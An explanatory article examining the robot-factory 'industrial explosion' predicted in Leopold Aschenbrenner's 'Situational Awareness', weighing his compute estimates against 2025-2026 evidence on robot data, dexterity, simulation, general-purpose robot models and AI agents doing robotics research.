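# The industrial explosion in Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness": robots, factories and dates

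## The essay and its chain from AGI to robot factories

The industrial explosion is a predicted burst of growth in physical production, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories without depending on human workers. Leopold Aschenbrenner set out the prediction in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays on the future of artificial intelligence that he published online in June 2024. He argues that once AI systems can do AI research, they will improve AI very quickly, and that the much better AI will then solve robotics, leading to the industrial explosion. In his view, whoever leads at that point would have an overwhelming economic and military advantage.

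### The author and his fund

Aschenbrenner is a German-born former OpenAI researcher who graduated from Columbia University at 19. According to a profile in Fortune (2025), he co-wrote a paper with the economist Philip Trammell as a student, then worked for the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on ways to control AI systems far smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. Aschenbrenner says that the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, and that the real reason for his firing was a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI denies that he was fired for raising security concerns.

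Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, at the same time as the essays. It invests in companies that would gain if his forecast came true, so he now makes money when other investors come to share his view. A spokesperson told Fortune that almost all of his net worth was in the fund. Sholto Douglas, a friend who works at the AI company Anthropic, sees this as proof of conviction, but several former OpenAI colleagues consider the whole enterprise hype repackaged for investors.

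The fund grew to $45 billion, largely on borrowed money, and nearly failed in July 2026 when AI-related shares fell. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reported that Aschenbrenner sold most of his public holdings to the investment firm Citadel and kept about $10 billion. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but gained 88.5% for the year through September, according to a letter to investors dated 24 November and reported by Dina (2026) in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*.

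These figures are poor evidence about robots, because the fund made and lost its money mainly on memory chips, data centres and electricity. Fortune (2026) reported that the fund's largest disclosed holding in March 2026 was the fuel-cell company Bloom Energy. The fund also holds a stake in Anthropic, which Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* estimated at $5 billion. Such bets can pay off for years without anyone building a robot factory. Dina notes, however, that the November letter adds robots to Aschenbrenner's list of bets.

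### The links of the chain

The argument depends on four terms. Aschenbrenner uses *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) to mean an AI that can do the job of a remote professional, including the job of an AI researcher. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than the best humans at all cognitive work. An *intelligence explosion* is the rapid growth in AI ability when AI does AI research, and an *industrial explosion* is the corresponding growth in physical output when robots and factories build more robots and factories.

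Most of the chain appears in the second chapter of Situational Awareness, *From AGI to Superintelligence*. The table lists the links in order and shows how much space each one gets in the essay.

| Link | What Aschenbrenner expects | Space in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | AI does the work of an AI researcher or engineer | A chapter of about 40 pages |
| Automated AI research | Millions of AI researchers speed up progress about tenfold | Most of a 28-page chapter |
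| Superintelligence | AI systems vastly smarter than people, running in billions of copies | Most of the same chapter, shared with automated research |
| Solved robotics | AI researchers work out how to make robots perform well | One bullet point and a short aside |
| Accelerated science | A century of research and development in a matter of years | One bullet point |
| Robot factories | Robots run factories and build new ones | One bullet point and a footnote |
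| Economic and military dominance | The leader can overpower any rival | A few paragraphs, then part of a later chapter on China |

Aschenbrenner supports the first three links with trendlines, a worked calculation and replies to five objections. For the next three he mostly says what he expects to happen, so the essay gives little reason to believe in the factories, even to a reader who accepts everything up to superintelligence.

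The links after superintelligence also don't form a strict sequence. Robot factories need working robots, but much of the science might not, and Aschenbrenner thinks an early superintelligence could perhaps disable an enemy's armed forces by hacking alone. If robotics progressed slowly, his forecast for the factories would fail, but some of his other forecasts could still hold.

### A hundred million AI researchers

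Aschenbrenner forecasts AGI by extending past trends. He measures progress by orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the algorithms. He expects effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. In his comparison, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He thinks another step of that size, together with fixes that turn chatbots into agents that can carry out long tasks, would produce something close to a remote co-worker.

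He then asks how many such workers the available chips could run. The calculation, in a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, starts from tens of millions of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, counted in units of the Nvidia A100. Each costs about $1 an hour. At the price of GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes. With 30 million GPUs the sum is:

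30 million GPUs × $1 an hour × 33,000 tokens per dollar ≈ 1 trillion tokens an hour

Aschenbrenner assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. Dividing the chips' hourly token output by that rate gives roughly 170 million human-equivalents working day and night. He rounds this to 200 million and reserves half of the chips for experiments, which leaves 100 million.

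Several of these inputs are guesses, above all the speed of human thought, but Aschenbrenner says he only wants to show that the idea is plausible. The calculation is robust enough for that, because even if the result were a hundred times too high, a laboratory would still have a million AI researchers, compared with a few hundred human ones in 2024.

The copies could also trade number for speed. Aschenbrenner borrows a rule from the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, by which *k*³ parallel copies of a model can give way to one copy that runs *k*² times faster. With *k* = 5, every 125 copies become a single copy 25 times as fast. If the originals ran at five times human speed, the result would be about a million researchers at roughly 100 times human speed. (That figure treats the 100 million as separate copies already running at five times human speed, although the earlier sum counted them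 at human speed. With consistent counting, the number is nearer 160,000.)

Aschenbrenner argues that this workforce could fit ten years of algorithmic progress into one. Algorithms have been getting more efficient by about half an order of magnitude (a little more than threefold) a year, so ten years of progress amounts to five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold. He calls the claim conservative, and it does allow for steeply diminishing returns, since it assumes that something like a million times more research effort would make progress only ten times as fast.

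### What could slow the research down

Aschenbrenner considers limited computing power for experiments the most serious obstacle. AI researchers learn by training models and seeing what happens, and a million extra researchers would not come with a matching increase in data centres. He argues that they would use the same chips at least ten times more effectively. They could test ideas on small models, check code exhaustively before running it, and learn to judge better which experiments are worth doing. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding bugs and low-value experiments would alone cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

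Aschenbrenner found his friend James Bradbury's version of the counterargument the most compelling. Bradbury argued that universities employ tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers yet contribute little to the most advanced models, probably because they lack chips. Aschenbrenner answers that most academics were working on other problems and had no access to the laboratories' accumulated know-how. That explains part of the gap, but it does not show how much a laboratory's own researchers would achieve if their numbers grew enormously and their supply of chips did not.

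Another objection is that ideas get harder to find. Drawing on his time in economics, Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms improved about a hundredfold over four years while the research effort at a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold. If a hundredfold gain in efficiency lets a laboratory run a hundred times more AI researchers, and the next hundredfold gain needs only ten times more research effort, then progress can sustain itself. But on his own trendlines, computing power also rose about a hundredfold in those four years, and it may explain some of the progress he credits to researchers. He adds that even if the process does not sustain itself, the initial jump in effort would be large enough to raise efficiency by several orders of magnitude before it faded. He also doubts that algorithms are close to any physical limit, since a human brain learns from far less data than a model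 does.

The last objection is that if AI does 70% of a job, the remaining 30% soon limits how fast the work gets done. Aschenbrenner accepts this and sketches a slower path, in which early systems that still need human help speed up the work by 1.5 to 2 times, better ones speed it up by three times or more, and only full automation gives the tenfold speedup.

Evidence from 2026 fits the start of that slower path. As 晓静 (2026) reported in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, Aschenbrenner wrote in his November letter that AI progress overall was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as before, and algorithmic progress two to three times as fast. He is an interested party, but he relies partly on METR, an independent evaluation group. Using Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that by October 2026 the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted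 for about 80% of the speed-up. That estimate covers only well-defined tasks, and the remaining hard parts of a researcher's job are probably not well defined.

The tenfold claim remains untested, and the workforce it depends on does not yet exist. At OpenAI's research organisation, AI agents now put in about eight working days for every human one, up from 0.7 in May 2025, according to the same letter. That ratio has grown very fast but is still far below 100,000 to one. The footnote's calculation also leaves no computing power for paying customers, whereas in September 2026 Anthropic devoted about 15% of its computing power to its own use of its Claude models.

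### Why the chain can start without robots

Aschenbrenner argues that AI research doesn't require robots, in reply to sceptics who often cite robotics as the reason AI will change the physical world slowly. A researcher reads papers, thinks of a question, writes code for an experiment, interprets the result and begins again, all on a computer. He agrees with economists that in an economy where machines do most tasks, the tasks they cannot do will hold back growth. But the first stage of his argument concerns only AI research, a small occupation. He writes that people may well still be getting ordinary haircuts when AI research is fully automated.

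Aschenbrenner thinks the main obstacle to robotics is software, so in this ordering automated researchers can take over the work if human engineers have not finished it when AGI arrives. Robots become necessary only when AI has to do physical work on a large scale. He pictures factories run first by people, then by AI with human workers, and finally by AI with robots. Superintelligence would therefore affect production before robots replace the workers.

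The early links still depend on physical industry. The 100 million researchers need tens of millions of chips and the electricity to run them, and human workers have to build the plants that supply both. Aschenbrenner devotes a chapter to that effort, and in the November 2026 letter he ties it more closely to robots. 晓静 describes a first phase of faster algorithms, already under way, and a second in which AI helps to design chips and robots gradually take over building and maintaining data centres. In that version, robots also ease the limit that computing power places on AI's growth.

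### Where the industrial idea came from

Aschenbrenner opens his chapter on the intelligence explosion with the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. The industrial half of Aschenbrenner's chain has a more recent source. In June 2023, a year before he published the essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Carl Shulman, a researcher who forecasts the effects of AI, for about eight hours. The first part, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, has "robot doublings" in its title. The conversation covered both halves of the chain, including how AI could speed up AI research and how quickly robots from existing factories could take over the economy.

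Aschenbrenner thanks both men for "formative discussions", and he cites work on the economics of the intelligence explosion by Shulman and Tom Davidson, who model how AI could accelerate growth. He later hired Shulman as the fund's director of research. An AI governance expert told Fortune that the essays as a whole attractively presented what was already common wisdom inside the leading laboratories. Shulman's and Aschenbrenner's similar forecasts about robot factories should therefore count as roughly one forecast.

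## The argument that robotics is a machine-learning problem

The factories in Aschenbrenner's forecast need robots that can replace human workers. In *Situational Awareness* he argues that building such robots is mainly a matter of machine learning, so AI will soon deliver them. The argument has six steps:

1. Robot hardware is close to good enough.
2. What robots lack is software to control their movements.
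3. A model has to learn that control from data, as language models learn from text.
4. Language models had the whole internet to learn from, and nothing comparable exists for robot actions.
5. Developers can make up for the shortage with multimodal models (which learn from images as well as text), simulation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.
6. If people have not managed this by the time AGI arrives, hundreds of millions of automated AI researchers very likely will.

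Aschenbrenner says he used to sympathise with people who expected robotics to hold AI back, but then changed his mind. He names no robot or experiment that persuaded him.

The argument combines three claims: that software is the main obstacle, that AI researchers could remove it, and that removing it would produce useful robots in large numbers. Even if software is the main obstacle, AI researchers might be unable to remove it, because better software might depend on data that only robots in the real world can collect. And even if they did remove it, the robots might still break down too often or cost too much.

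### The shortage of robot data

The fourth step has the best support. *GR00T N1*, a 2025 paper on NVIDIA's model for humanoid robots, confirms that no internet-scale collection of humanoid data exists. Developers can pool recordings from different robots, but this only partly helps because the robots' bodies, sensors and controls vary so much.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, estimated in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot recordings he knew of held about one year of data. YouTube has some 35,000 years of video, but video doesn't include the motor commands a robot would need to repeat the actions shown.

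The gap has narrowed since then. The start-up Generalist AI trained its GEN-0 model on 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, of real-world handling of objects, and declared in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that data no longer limited robotics. For its successor, GEN-1, the company used half a million hours, or about 57 years, according to The Robot Report. This reduces the gap on Goldberg's scale to less than 2,000-fold.

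Others in the industry still see a shortage of data. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*, quotes the founders of Dexory, which makes a warehouse robot, as saying that AI for the physical world is far behind digital AI because it lacks data. People disagree partly because nobody knows how much data a general-purpose robot needs. Goldberg's comparison assumes that it needs as much as a chatbot, but a robot with one narrow job can work with only a few minutes of data.

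### Teaching a robot to insert a cable

Cable insertion, which is routine for people but hard for robots, shows how the techniques work. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that automated the task on an electric-motor production line in South Korea, where it had been the only step still done by hand. The robot had to push three cables through holes in a circuit board and solder them. The motors arrived at random angles, the cables bent as the gripper moved them, and the clearance between cable and hole was only 0.3 to 0.6 mm.

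The engineers used imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy recorded demonstrations. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the usual way to record them, called teleoperation, in which a person moves the robot through the task by remote control while a computer logs camera images and joint positions. During training, the model receives one moment of the recording and predicts the next movement, and the software adjusts the model to bring its prediction closer to what the person did. The result is a *policy*, a program that turns the robot's sensor readings into its next action. For the cable task, Kim and colleagues recorded 180 demonstrations in about 19 minutes.

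A well-known weakness of copying is that a small error can put the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, where its next movement will probably be worse. *Spacetime Optimal-Transport Attention for Visuo-Haptic Imitation Learning of Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) found this when a robot handled a wiring connector from an Audi. Successful attempts took about ten seconds on average, close to a human operator's time, but some took 20 to 100 seconds. Seven of the 200 attempts ran out of time.

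Kim and colleagues tackled the problem by running the trained policy, seeing where it failed, and recording corrections from those positions. With this method, known as DAgger, they needed only five more demonstrations, totalling 16 seconds. Some of these trained the policy to detect when the cable was fully inserted.

The robot used machine learning for only part of the job. Conventional code set the order of the steps, and a force sensor under the motor detected stuck cables, which the cameras couldn't show clearly. When the force rose too high, the robot pulled the cable back a few millimetres and tried again. In a run of just over five hours, it completed 322 of 324 insertions. It took 159 seconds per motor, compared with 141 for experienced workers.

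This result supports the second step of the argument, since the robot used ordinary arms, a two-finger gripper and colour cameras. It also suggests that the third step is too simple, because much of the new software was conventional engineering. Goldberg recommends combining such engineering with machine learning to get robots into paid work, where they can collect more data. Ambi Robotics, a package-sorting company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years. The need for conventional code weakens Aschenbrenner's case only slightly, though, because AI can also write that code.

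### Getting more from fewer demonstrations

Those demonstrations taught the robot one job at one station. The other techniques on Aschenbrenner's list are meant to spare people from repeating the process for every new job.

A multimodal model has already learned from the internet what cables and sockets look like, and it can understand an instruction to use the left-hand port, so robot data only has to teach it the movements. Kyle Vedder, a robot-learning researcher, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also learned from teleoperation recordings and first-person video. Vedder says in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that the model can control robots on basic tasks without further training.

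Synthetic data replaces human demonstrations with computer-generated ones. In *WireCraft* (2026), a scripted robot plugs in cables inside a simulator. The script varies the angle of approach and the grip between attempts. It also gives the robot a 30% chance of dropping the connector in mid-air and picking it up again, so that a policy trained on the recordings can learn to recover from mistakes.

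In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers often start with imitation, because a policy that never succeeds gives training nothing to strengthen. *Behavioral Cloning for Robotic Connector Assembly* (2026) found that imitation could provide that start. With one greyscale camera and a force sensor, its policies inserted connectors more than 90% of the time on average.

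Practice on real robots is slow and can damage them, so developers prefer to do most of it in simulation. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that the start-up Skild AI trained its S1 model to play football, first with drills based on human movement and then through more than 140 years of simulated self-play, before running it on real robots.

A simulator is useful only if what works in it also works on a real robot. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* defines the gap between the two by comparing what happens after the same command:

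simulated next state = f_sim(current state, command, simulator settings)

real next state = f_real(current state, command)

A simulator's settings include quantities such as an object's mass. If these settings are wrong, or if the simulator leaves out something important, the simulation differs from reality and a policy may learn movements that fail on a real robot.

Goldberg writes that simulation works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but is unreliable for handling objects. Friction depends on microscopic differences between surfaces, and soft materials change shape when a gripper touches them. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Skild's footballers are therefore weak evidence that a robot could learn to insert cables in the same way.

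Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic tested cable insertion in a 2026 contest. Teams trained their models in simulators, and the ten best then ran them on a real robot. One solo entrant reports in *Intrinsic AI Challenge* (2026) that their program scored 286 out of 300 when it received exact positions, but calls the real-world evaluation "a different animal entirely". Much of the difficulty evidently lay in finding the port and the cable by camera, which the robot must do before friction matters.

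### Whether the hardware is good enough

The first step of the argument holds for robot arms. Elite Robots (2026), which supplied arms to Generalist AI, says its arms run an average of 100,000 hours between failures and return to a position to within 0.02 mm. These are the company's own figures, but 0.02 mm is far finer than the motor line required.

Hands are much less developed. Rodney Brooks, who led robotics research at MIT and now builds wheeled warehouse robots, is the best-known critic of the current approach. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he wrote that nobody had made jointed fingers strong, robust and long-lasting enough for real industrial work. Factories mostly use suction cups or grippers with two parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s. In an earlier piece, Brooks listed five things that better hands would need at the same time. Two were algorithms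 for grasping, but the other three were cheap mechanisms, durable skin and long-lasting sensors.

How much this matters depends on what the robots have to do. A humanoid that takes over existing jobs needs something like a human hand, but a factory designed for robots can use parts that a simple gripper can hold. Its builders can also put sensors in the workbench, as Kim and colleagues did. Aschenbrenner's self-building factories could be designed this way, although someone would first have to redesign a great many products and machines.

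Batteries are mainly a problem for robots that move around. A fixed arm can run on mains power, while a walking robot has to carry its own energy and stop to recharge or change batteries. An owner can cover the gaps with extra robots, at extra cost. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks saying that today's machines are perhaps four times as large as they need to be, so their price might eventually fall fourfold. That would be a modest gain by the standards of computer chips, but the estimate leaves out any savings from mass production.

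Teleoperation can show what a robot's hardware is capable of. A person working the robot by remote control supplies human judgement, so any task the person can complete is within the machine's physical abilities. The Audi connector is one such task. Failures are harder to interpret, because the remote controls may be at fault. Brooks cites his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that operators usually feel no force at the robot's wrists and can do little with its fingers except open and close them. Holson estimates their precision at one to three centimetres, which is enough for folding towels. Software is clearly the main obstacle for tasks of that kind, but finer work may require better hands as well as better software.

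### Brooks's case about touch

Brooks's deeper objection is that companies are collecting the wrong data. He accepts that learning from huge datasets transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language. But in each case, he argues, engineers first put the data into a form that kept the information people use. Speech recognition, for example, drew on decades of work by telephone engineers to identify which parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record, store and replay touch.

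He considers touch essential to dexterity. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with around 1,000 in each fingertip. In an experiment by the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she needed about four times as long, even though she could see and still had feeling in the rest of her hand. Video of people at work, which the robot makers Figure and Tesla had adopted as training material, contains no information about touch.

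Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong kind of skill. A standard policy maps what the robot senses directly to its next movement, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest in the question, since investors have asked him why they should fund wheeled robots if humanoids are about to take over.

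Those who expect scale to be enough point to results like Generalist AI's, in which prediction errors fell steadily as training data grew. Leading roboticists are divided. Six of them formally debated whether "data will solve robotics and automation" at a conference in Atlanta in May 2025, as MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports. Generalist AI's results are encouraging, but they measure how well a model predicts the next movement in a recording, not whether a robot completes a task. A robot also can't learn about forces from recordings that don't capture them, however many there are.

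Another reply is to collect touch data. Niu, Liu and colleagues gathered 100 hours of touch-rich recordings for *T-Rex* and trained a policy that reacts to what the robot feels, which they tested on 12 real-world tasks. Their dataset is tiny compared with Generalist AI's, but it begins to fill the gap Brooks described. The cable experiments also suggest that some factory jobs need only a crude sense of touch, since a single force sensor was enough on the motor line. Brooks's argument is therefore strong against training on video alone but weaker against the idea that robotics is a learning problem, because his own remedy includes better training data.

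### What automated researchers could speed up

The sixth step depends on how research works. Aschenbrenner accepts that limited computing power for experiments would hold back even a vast number of automated AI researchers. Robotics research is also limited by physical trials, because a gripper takes the same time to close no matter how fast its designer thinks.

If physical trials take up a fifth of the time in a robotics project and automated researchers do everything else 100 times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208 of the original time, which is less than a fivefold speedup. If the researchers also choose their trials so well that they need only a tenth as many, the time falls to 0.02 + 0.008 = 0.028 of the original, and the project runs about 36 times faster. The one-fifth share is invented, but the example shows that the speedup depends heavily on how many trials researchers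 can avoid by choosing them well.

Extra robots can also speed up testing. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 insertions, engineers need about 3,000 insertions in a row without a failure. At the motor line's pace, that takes one robot 44 hours, but 100 robots could do it in under half an hour. Durability is harder to test this way. Testing whether a hand lasts 10,000 hours takes more than a year of continuous use, unless engineers find a reliable way to wear it out faster.

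AI systems can already do some of the research. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models at Anthropic. When the models controlled a simulated robot arm directly, they completed at most 5.5% of kitchen tasks. But Aschenbrenner's argument depends on a different skill, building good controllers. Given four hours and a GPU, the best models trained fairly competent controllers for a four-legged robot, though none got a humanoid to stand up from the floor.

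Other work suggests the same. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes a study in which language models struggled to write control code without components designed by people, but automated debugging and a growing library of reusable functions closed much of the gap. In *GaP* (2026), AI agents assembled a program for plugging in USB-C cables that succeeded in 121 of 130 attempts on a real robot. When the robot had to fill seven ports in ascending order, it got 32 of 35 insertions right but finished only two of five sequences without a mistake.

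Newer AI models are better at engineering than earlier ones. Latent Space tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported that the model could choose and train models, label data and debug whole systems. These tasks are a large part of a robotics researcher's work, and AI may take them over well before it can run a laboratory full of robots.

### Bradbury's objection applied to robots

Bradbury objected that academics add little to the most advanced AI models because they lack chips. The equivalent worry in robotics is a lack of robots and data. Aschenbrenner gives several replies to Bradbury, some of which apply to robotics better than others.

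| Aschenbrenner's reply | Does it carry over to robots? |
|---|---|
| Allowing for quality, the academics number only in the thousands, far fewer than the automated researchers would | Yes |
| Most academics were not working on language models | Hardly. Academics have worked on robot hands since 1961 |
| Academics lack the laboratories' unpublished know-how | Partly. Companies keep much of their data private, but many robotics methods are public |
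| Human researchers cannot read every paper or spend a decade checking code | Yes for thinking and programming, but not for physical trials |
| Google DeepMind reportedly has more computing power than OpenAI, yet has not pulled far ahead | Unclear. A fair test would compare companies with similar talent and very different amounts of robot data |

The objection is stronger for robots than for language models. Vedder describes robot learning as "science rich and data poor". If he is right, automated researchers would contribute most to the science, which the field already has plenty of. They would have to get around the shortage of data by inventing cheaper ways to collect it or making better simulators.

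Aschenbrenner writes in a footnote that he expects superintelligent systems to do as much research as possible in simulation, and he mentions AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Vedder makes a more detailed case for simulation. He argues that imitation alone will not make robots reliable, because people cannot keep recording corrections for every new task. He proposes building simulations from real-world data, training policies in them through reinforcement learning, and moving the policies back to real robots.

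Simulation suits automated researchers, who could write the simulators, compare their predictions with real trials, and correct the errors. Each physical trial could then support a vast amount of simulated practice. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring, and nobody has comparable measurements for friction, soft cables and worn parts. Goldberg says researchers agree that accurate simulation of object handling is a "Grand Challenge". Simulation is probably the best way for faster thinking to speed up progress in robotics, though so far it has worked much better for walking than for assembly.

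### From good software to useful robots

Even with good control software, much work would remain at each workplace. On the motor line, a worker came back every 12 to 15 minutes to load the motors and cables and take away the finished products. Engineers also had to record demonstrations, place sensors and connect the robot to the existing equipment.

Small error rates also add up over many steps. The Robot Report notes that Generalist AI has said some tasks need a success rate above 99% to be useful. If a product takes 100 steps and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time, only about 37% of the products will have no errors. People can catch and repair the faults, but a factory run entirely by robots would need other robots to do so.

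A reliable robot would still have to be mass-produced, which has limits of its own. Aschenbrenner accepts that physical testing and the first round of robot production could cause a delay of "a few years". He doesn't estimate how many robots, or what kinds, the world would need before robots could build their own factories.

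## What general-purpose robot models can do

The robot on the South Korean motor line could do only one job. Robots that run factories and build new ones would have to switch between many jobs, and developers hope to make this possible with general-purpose robot models. Each model is a single neural network that controls one or more kinds of robot across many tasks. These models have improved a great deal since Aschenbrenner published his essay. The best ones now fold laundry and make espresso reliably, but they still fail in roughly 20% to 40% of attempts at tasks they weren't trained on.

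### From pictures and words to movements

Most general-purpose robot models are vision-language-action models. Developers take a language model that can already process images and train it on robot recordings until it can turn a camera picture and a written instruction into movements. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces the method to Google's 2023 model RT-2, which was trained on 130,000 demonstrations. The largest version needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second.

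The start-up Physical Intelligence released a much faster model, π0.7, in April 2026. It has about 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with 55 billion in the largest RT-2. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) explain in *π0.7* that the model plans 50 movements at a time, enough for one second on most of the company's robots. Each plan takes 38 to 127 milliseconds to compute.

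Much of the improvement came from labelling the training data. The recordings range from fast, neat work to slow or clumsy work, and a model that copies them all learns an average. Physical Intelligence therefore labelled recordings with their length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. In use, the robot's prompt specifies a fast run of quality 5 without mistakes. A second network can also generate an image of how the scene should look a few moments later, which gives the robot a more exact target than words do.

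### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 on one-armed and two-armed robots with simple two-jaw grippers. On tasks from its training data, the model's success rate was often above 90%. It matched earlier models that the company had specialised for single tasks through reinforcement learning, and it finished more laundry and cardboard boxes per hour than they did. In four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it, π0.7 followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than its predecessors.

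On new tasks, or familiar tasks with a new robot, the success rate fell to between 60% and 80%. In the most informative of these tests, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms. The company had folding data from small, light robots but none from these arms. The model succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who had never folded shirts with those arms either. People operating the small robots had often tilted the gripper, but the model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms.

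The comparison favors the model, because the operators had no practice and worked by remote control. People folding shirts with their own hands hardly ever fail. The motor-line robot, which was slightly slower than experienced workers, is a better comparison with people, but it had only one job to learn.

Robot models still need coaching on longer tasks. π0.7 could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to, but it could when a person talked it through the steps. The company then used such coaching sessions to train another model to give the instructions. On five new tasks, π0.7 did about as well with that model's instructions as with a person's, so the company needed only a few coaching sessions instead of new teleoperation recordings. Ai and colleagues caution that they can't be sure how new these tasks were, because their large training dataset may include related skills.

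Google DeepMind has also moved skills between robots. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes one model that controls two kinds of two-armed robot and the humanoid Apollo without extra training for each machine. If this works widely, a company that designs a better robot will not have to collect all its data again, which would help a robot buildout with changing designs.

### More data and more varied data

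Generalist AI measured how more data reduces prediction errors, while Physical Intelligence tested how it affects a robot's work. It sorted its recordings of laundry folding by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. Models trained with labels for quality and speed kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average recording got worse. Without the labels, adding the poorer recordings could make the model worse.

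The variety of the data mattered too. The company trained one model without the most varied fifth of its robot data and another without a random fifth. The first did much worse on new tasks, even though both had the same amount of data. The size of a dataset, such as Generalist AI's half a million hours, is therefore only a rough guide to what a model can learn. A company that collected another half a million hours of the same few jobs could gain much less than it would from more varied recordings.

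These experiments support the view that robotics is a learning problem, but they cover only one family of laundry tasks and a few short new ones. They don't show how much data a robot would need to be as reliable as a factory worker.

### Tests outside the developers' laboratories

Physical Intelligence has also put its models into real workplaces. According to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), π0.7's predecessor ran a laundry robot at Sea Breeze Cleaners without human help 92% of the time. If a person has to help for the remaining 8%, they can look after at most 12 robots, and fewer when several need help at once. In a warehouse, the same model packaged 165 items an hour, or one every 22 seconds. The autonomy and packaging figures both come from Physical Intelligence.

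Independent tests make it easier to compare systems. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that tests general-purpose robot models in simulation and on real robots. In September 2026, OpenAI's general language model GPT-6 Astra briefly took first place, ahead of specialised models including Physical Intelligence's π0.5. This surprised many roboticists, although π0.5 was by then two generations old.

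Astra is not yet a practical robot controller, because it stops for seconds at a time to think about its next movement. Williams quotes Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich, who thinks a single large model could both reason and control a robot well. Williams also quotes Zeyu Shen of Princeton, who doubts that Astra will take over robot control, since it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on board a robot. Even if Shen is right, models like Astra could still do the work of robotics engineers, which is the role Aschenbrenner's argument depends on.

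### AI agents as robotics engineers

Several groups have now let AI agents do robotics research on a small scale. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) put an agent in charge of training a simulated four-legged robot. The agent had to work on the reward (the score that training is meant to raise), terrain, simulator start-up problems and four GPUs running at once, so much of its job was troubleshooting. In *PyRUA-REAL* (2026), two agents share the work on real robots. The "researcher" chooses the approach, sets the goal of each experiment and decides when to give up on an idea. The "engineer" writes and tests the code, and hands the problem back if repeated changes bring no progress.

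*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a much broader test, with seven language models, 330 simulated tasks and more than four years of combined agent running time. In the basic version, an agent writes a program to control the robot for a given task, runs it, works out what went wrong and tries again. It can use tools that people have supplied, such as one that finds objects in an image and one that moves the gripper to a given position. Once it finishes, it saves useful code and notes in a library for later tasks. A separate judge then tests the program from starting positions the agent has never seen.

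Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 97% on the easiest set of simulated tasks with an hour per task, and 68% on the hardest, 105 tasks in cluttered scenes, with two hours per task. Earlier in 2026, in the study that The Decoder described, none of twelve language models could match the reliability of human-written programs when given a single attempt. The results aren't directly comparable because Opus 5 had time to correct its mistakes, but human engineers also get programs to work by correcting mistakes.

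Wang and colleagues then moved to a real two-armed robot. Each agent could practise a task for up to 12 hours and also had to learn to reset the scene, for example by taking the banana back out of the bowl. An operator then set up new scenes for the test. The table compares finished programs, which run without the language model, with live control, in which GPT-6 Astra looks at the scene and chooses each movement.

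| Task | Claude Fable 5.1, program | GPT-6 Astra, program | GPT-6 Astra, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a banana in a bowl | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Stand a cup upright | 70% | 50% | 100% |
| Stack blocks | 71% | 17% | 60% |
| Spell "SEAR" with letters | 40% | 30% | 100% |
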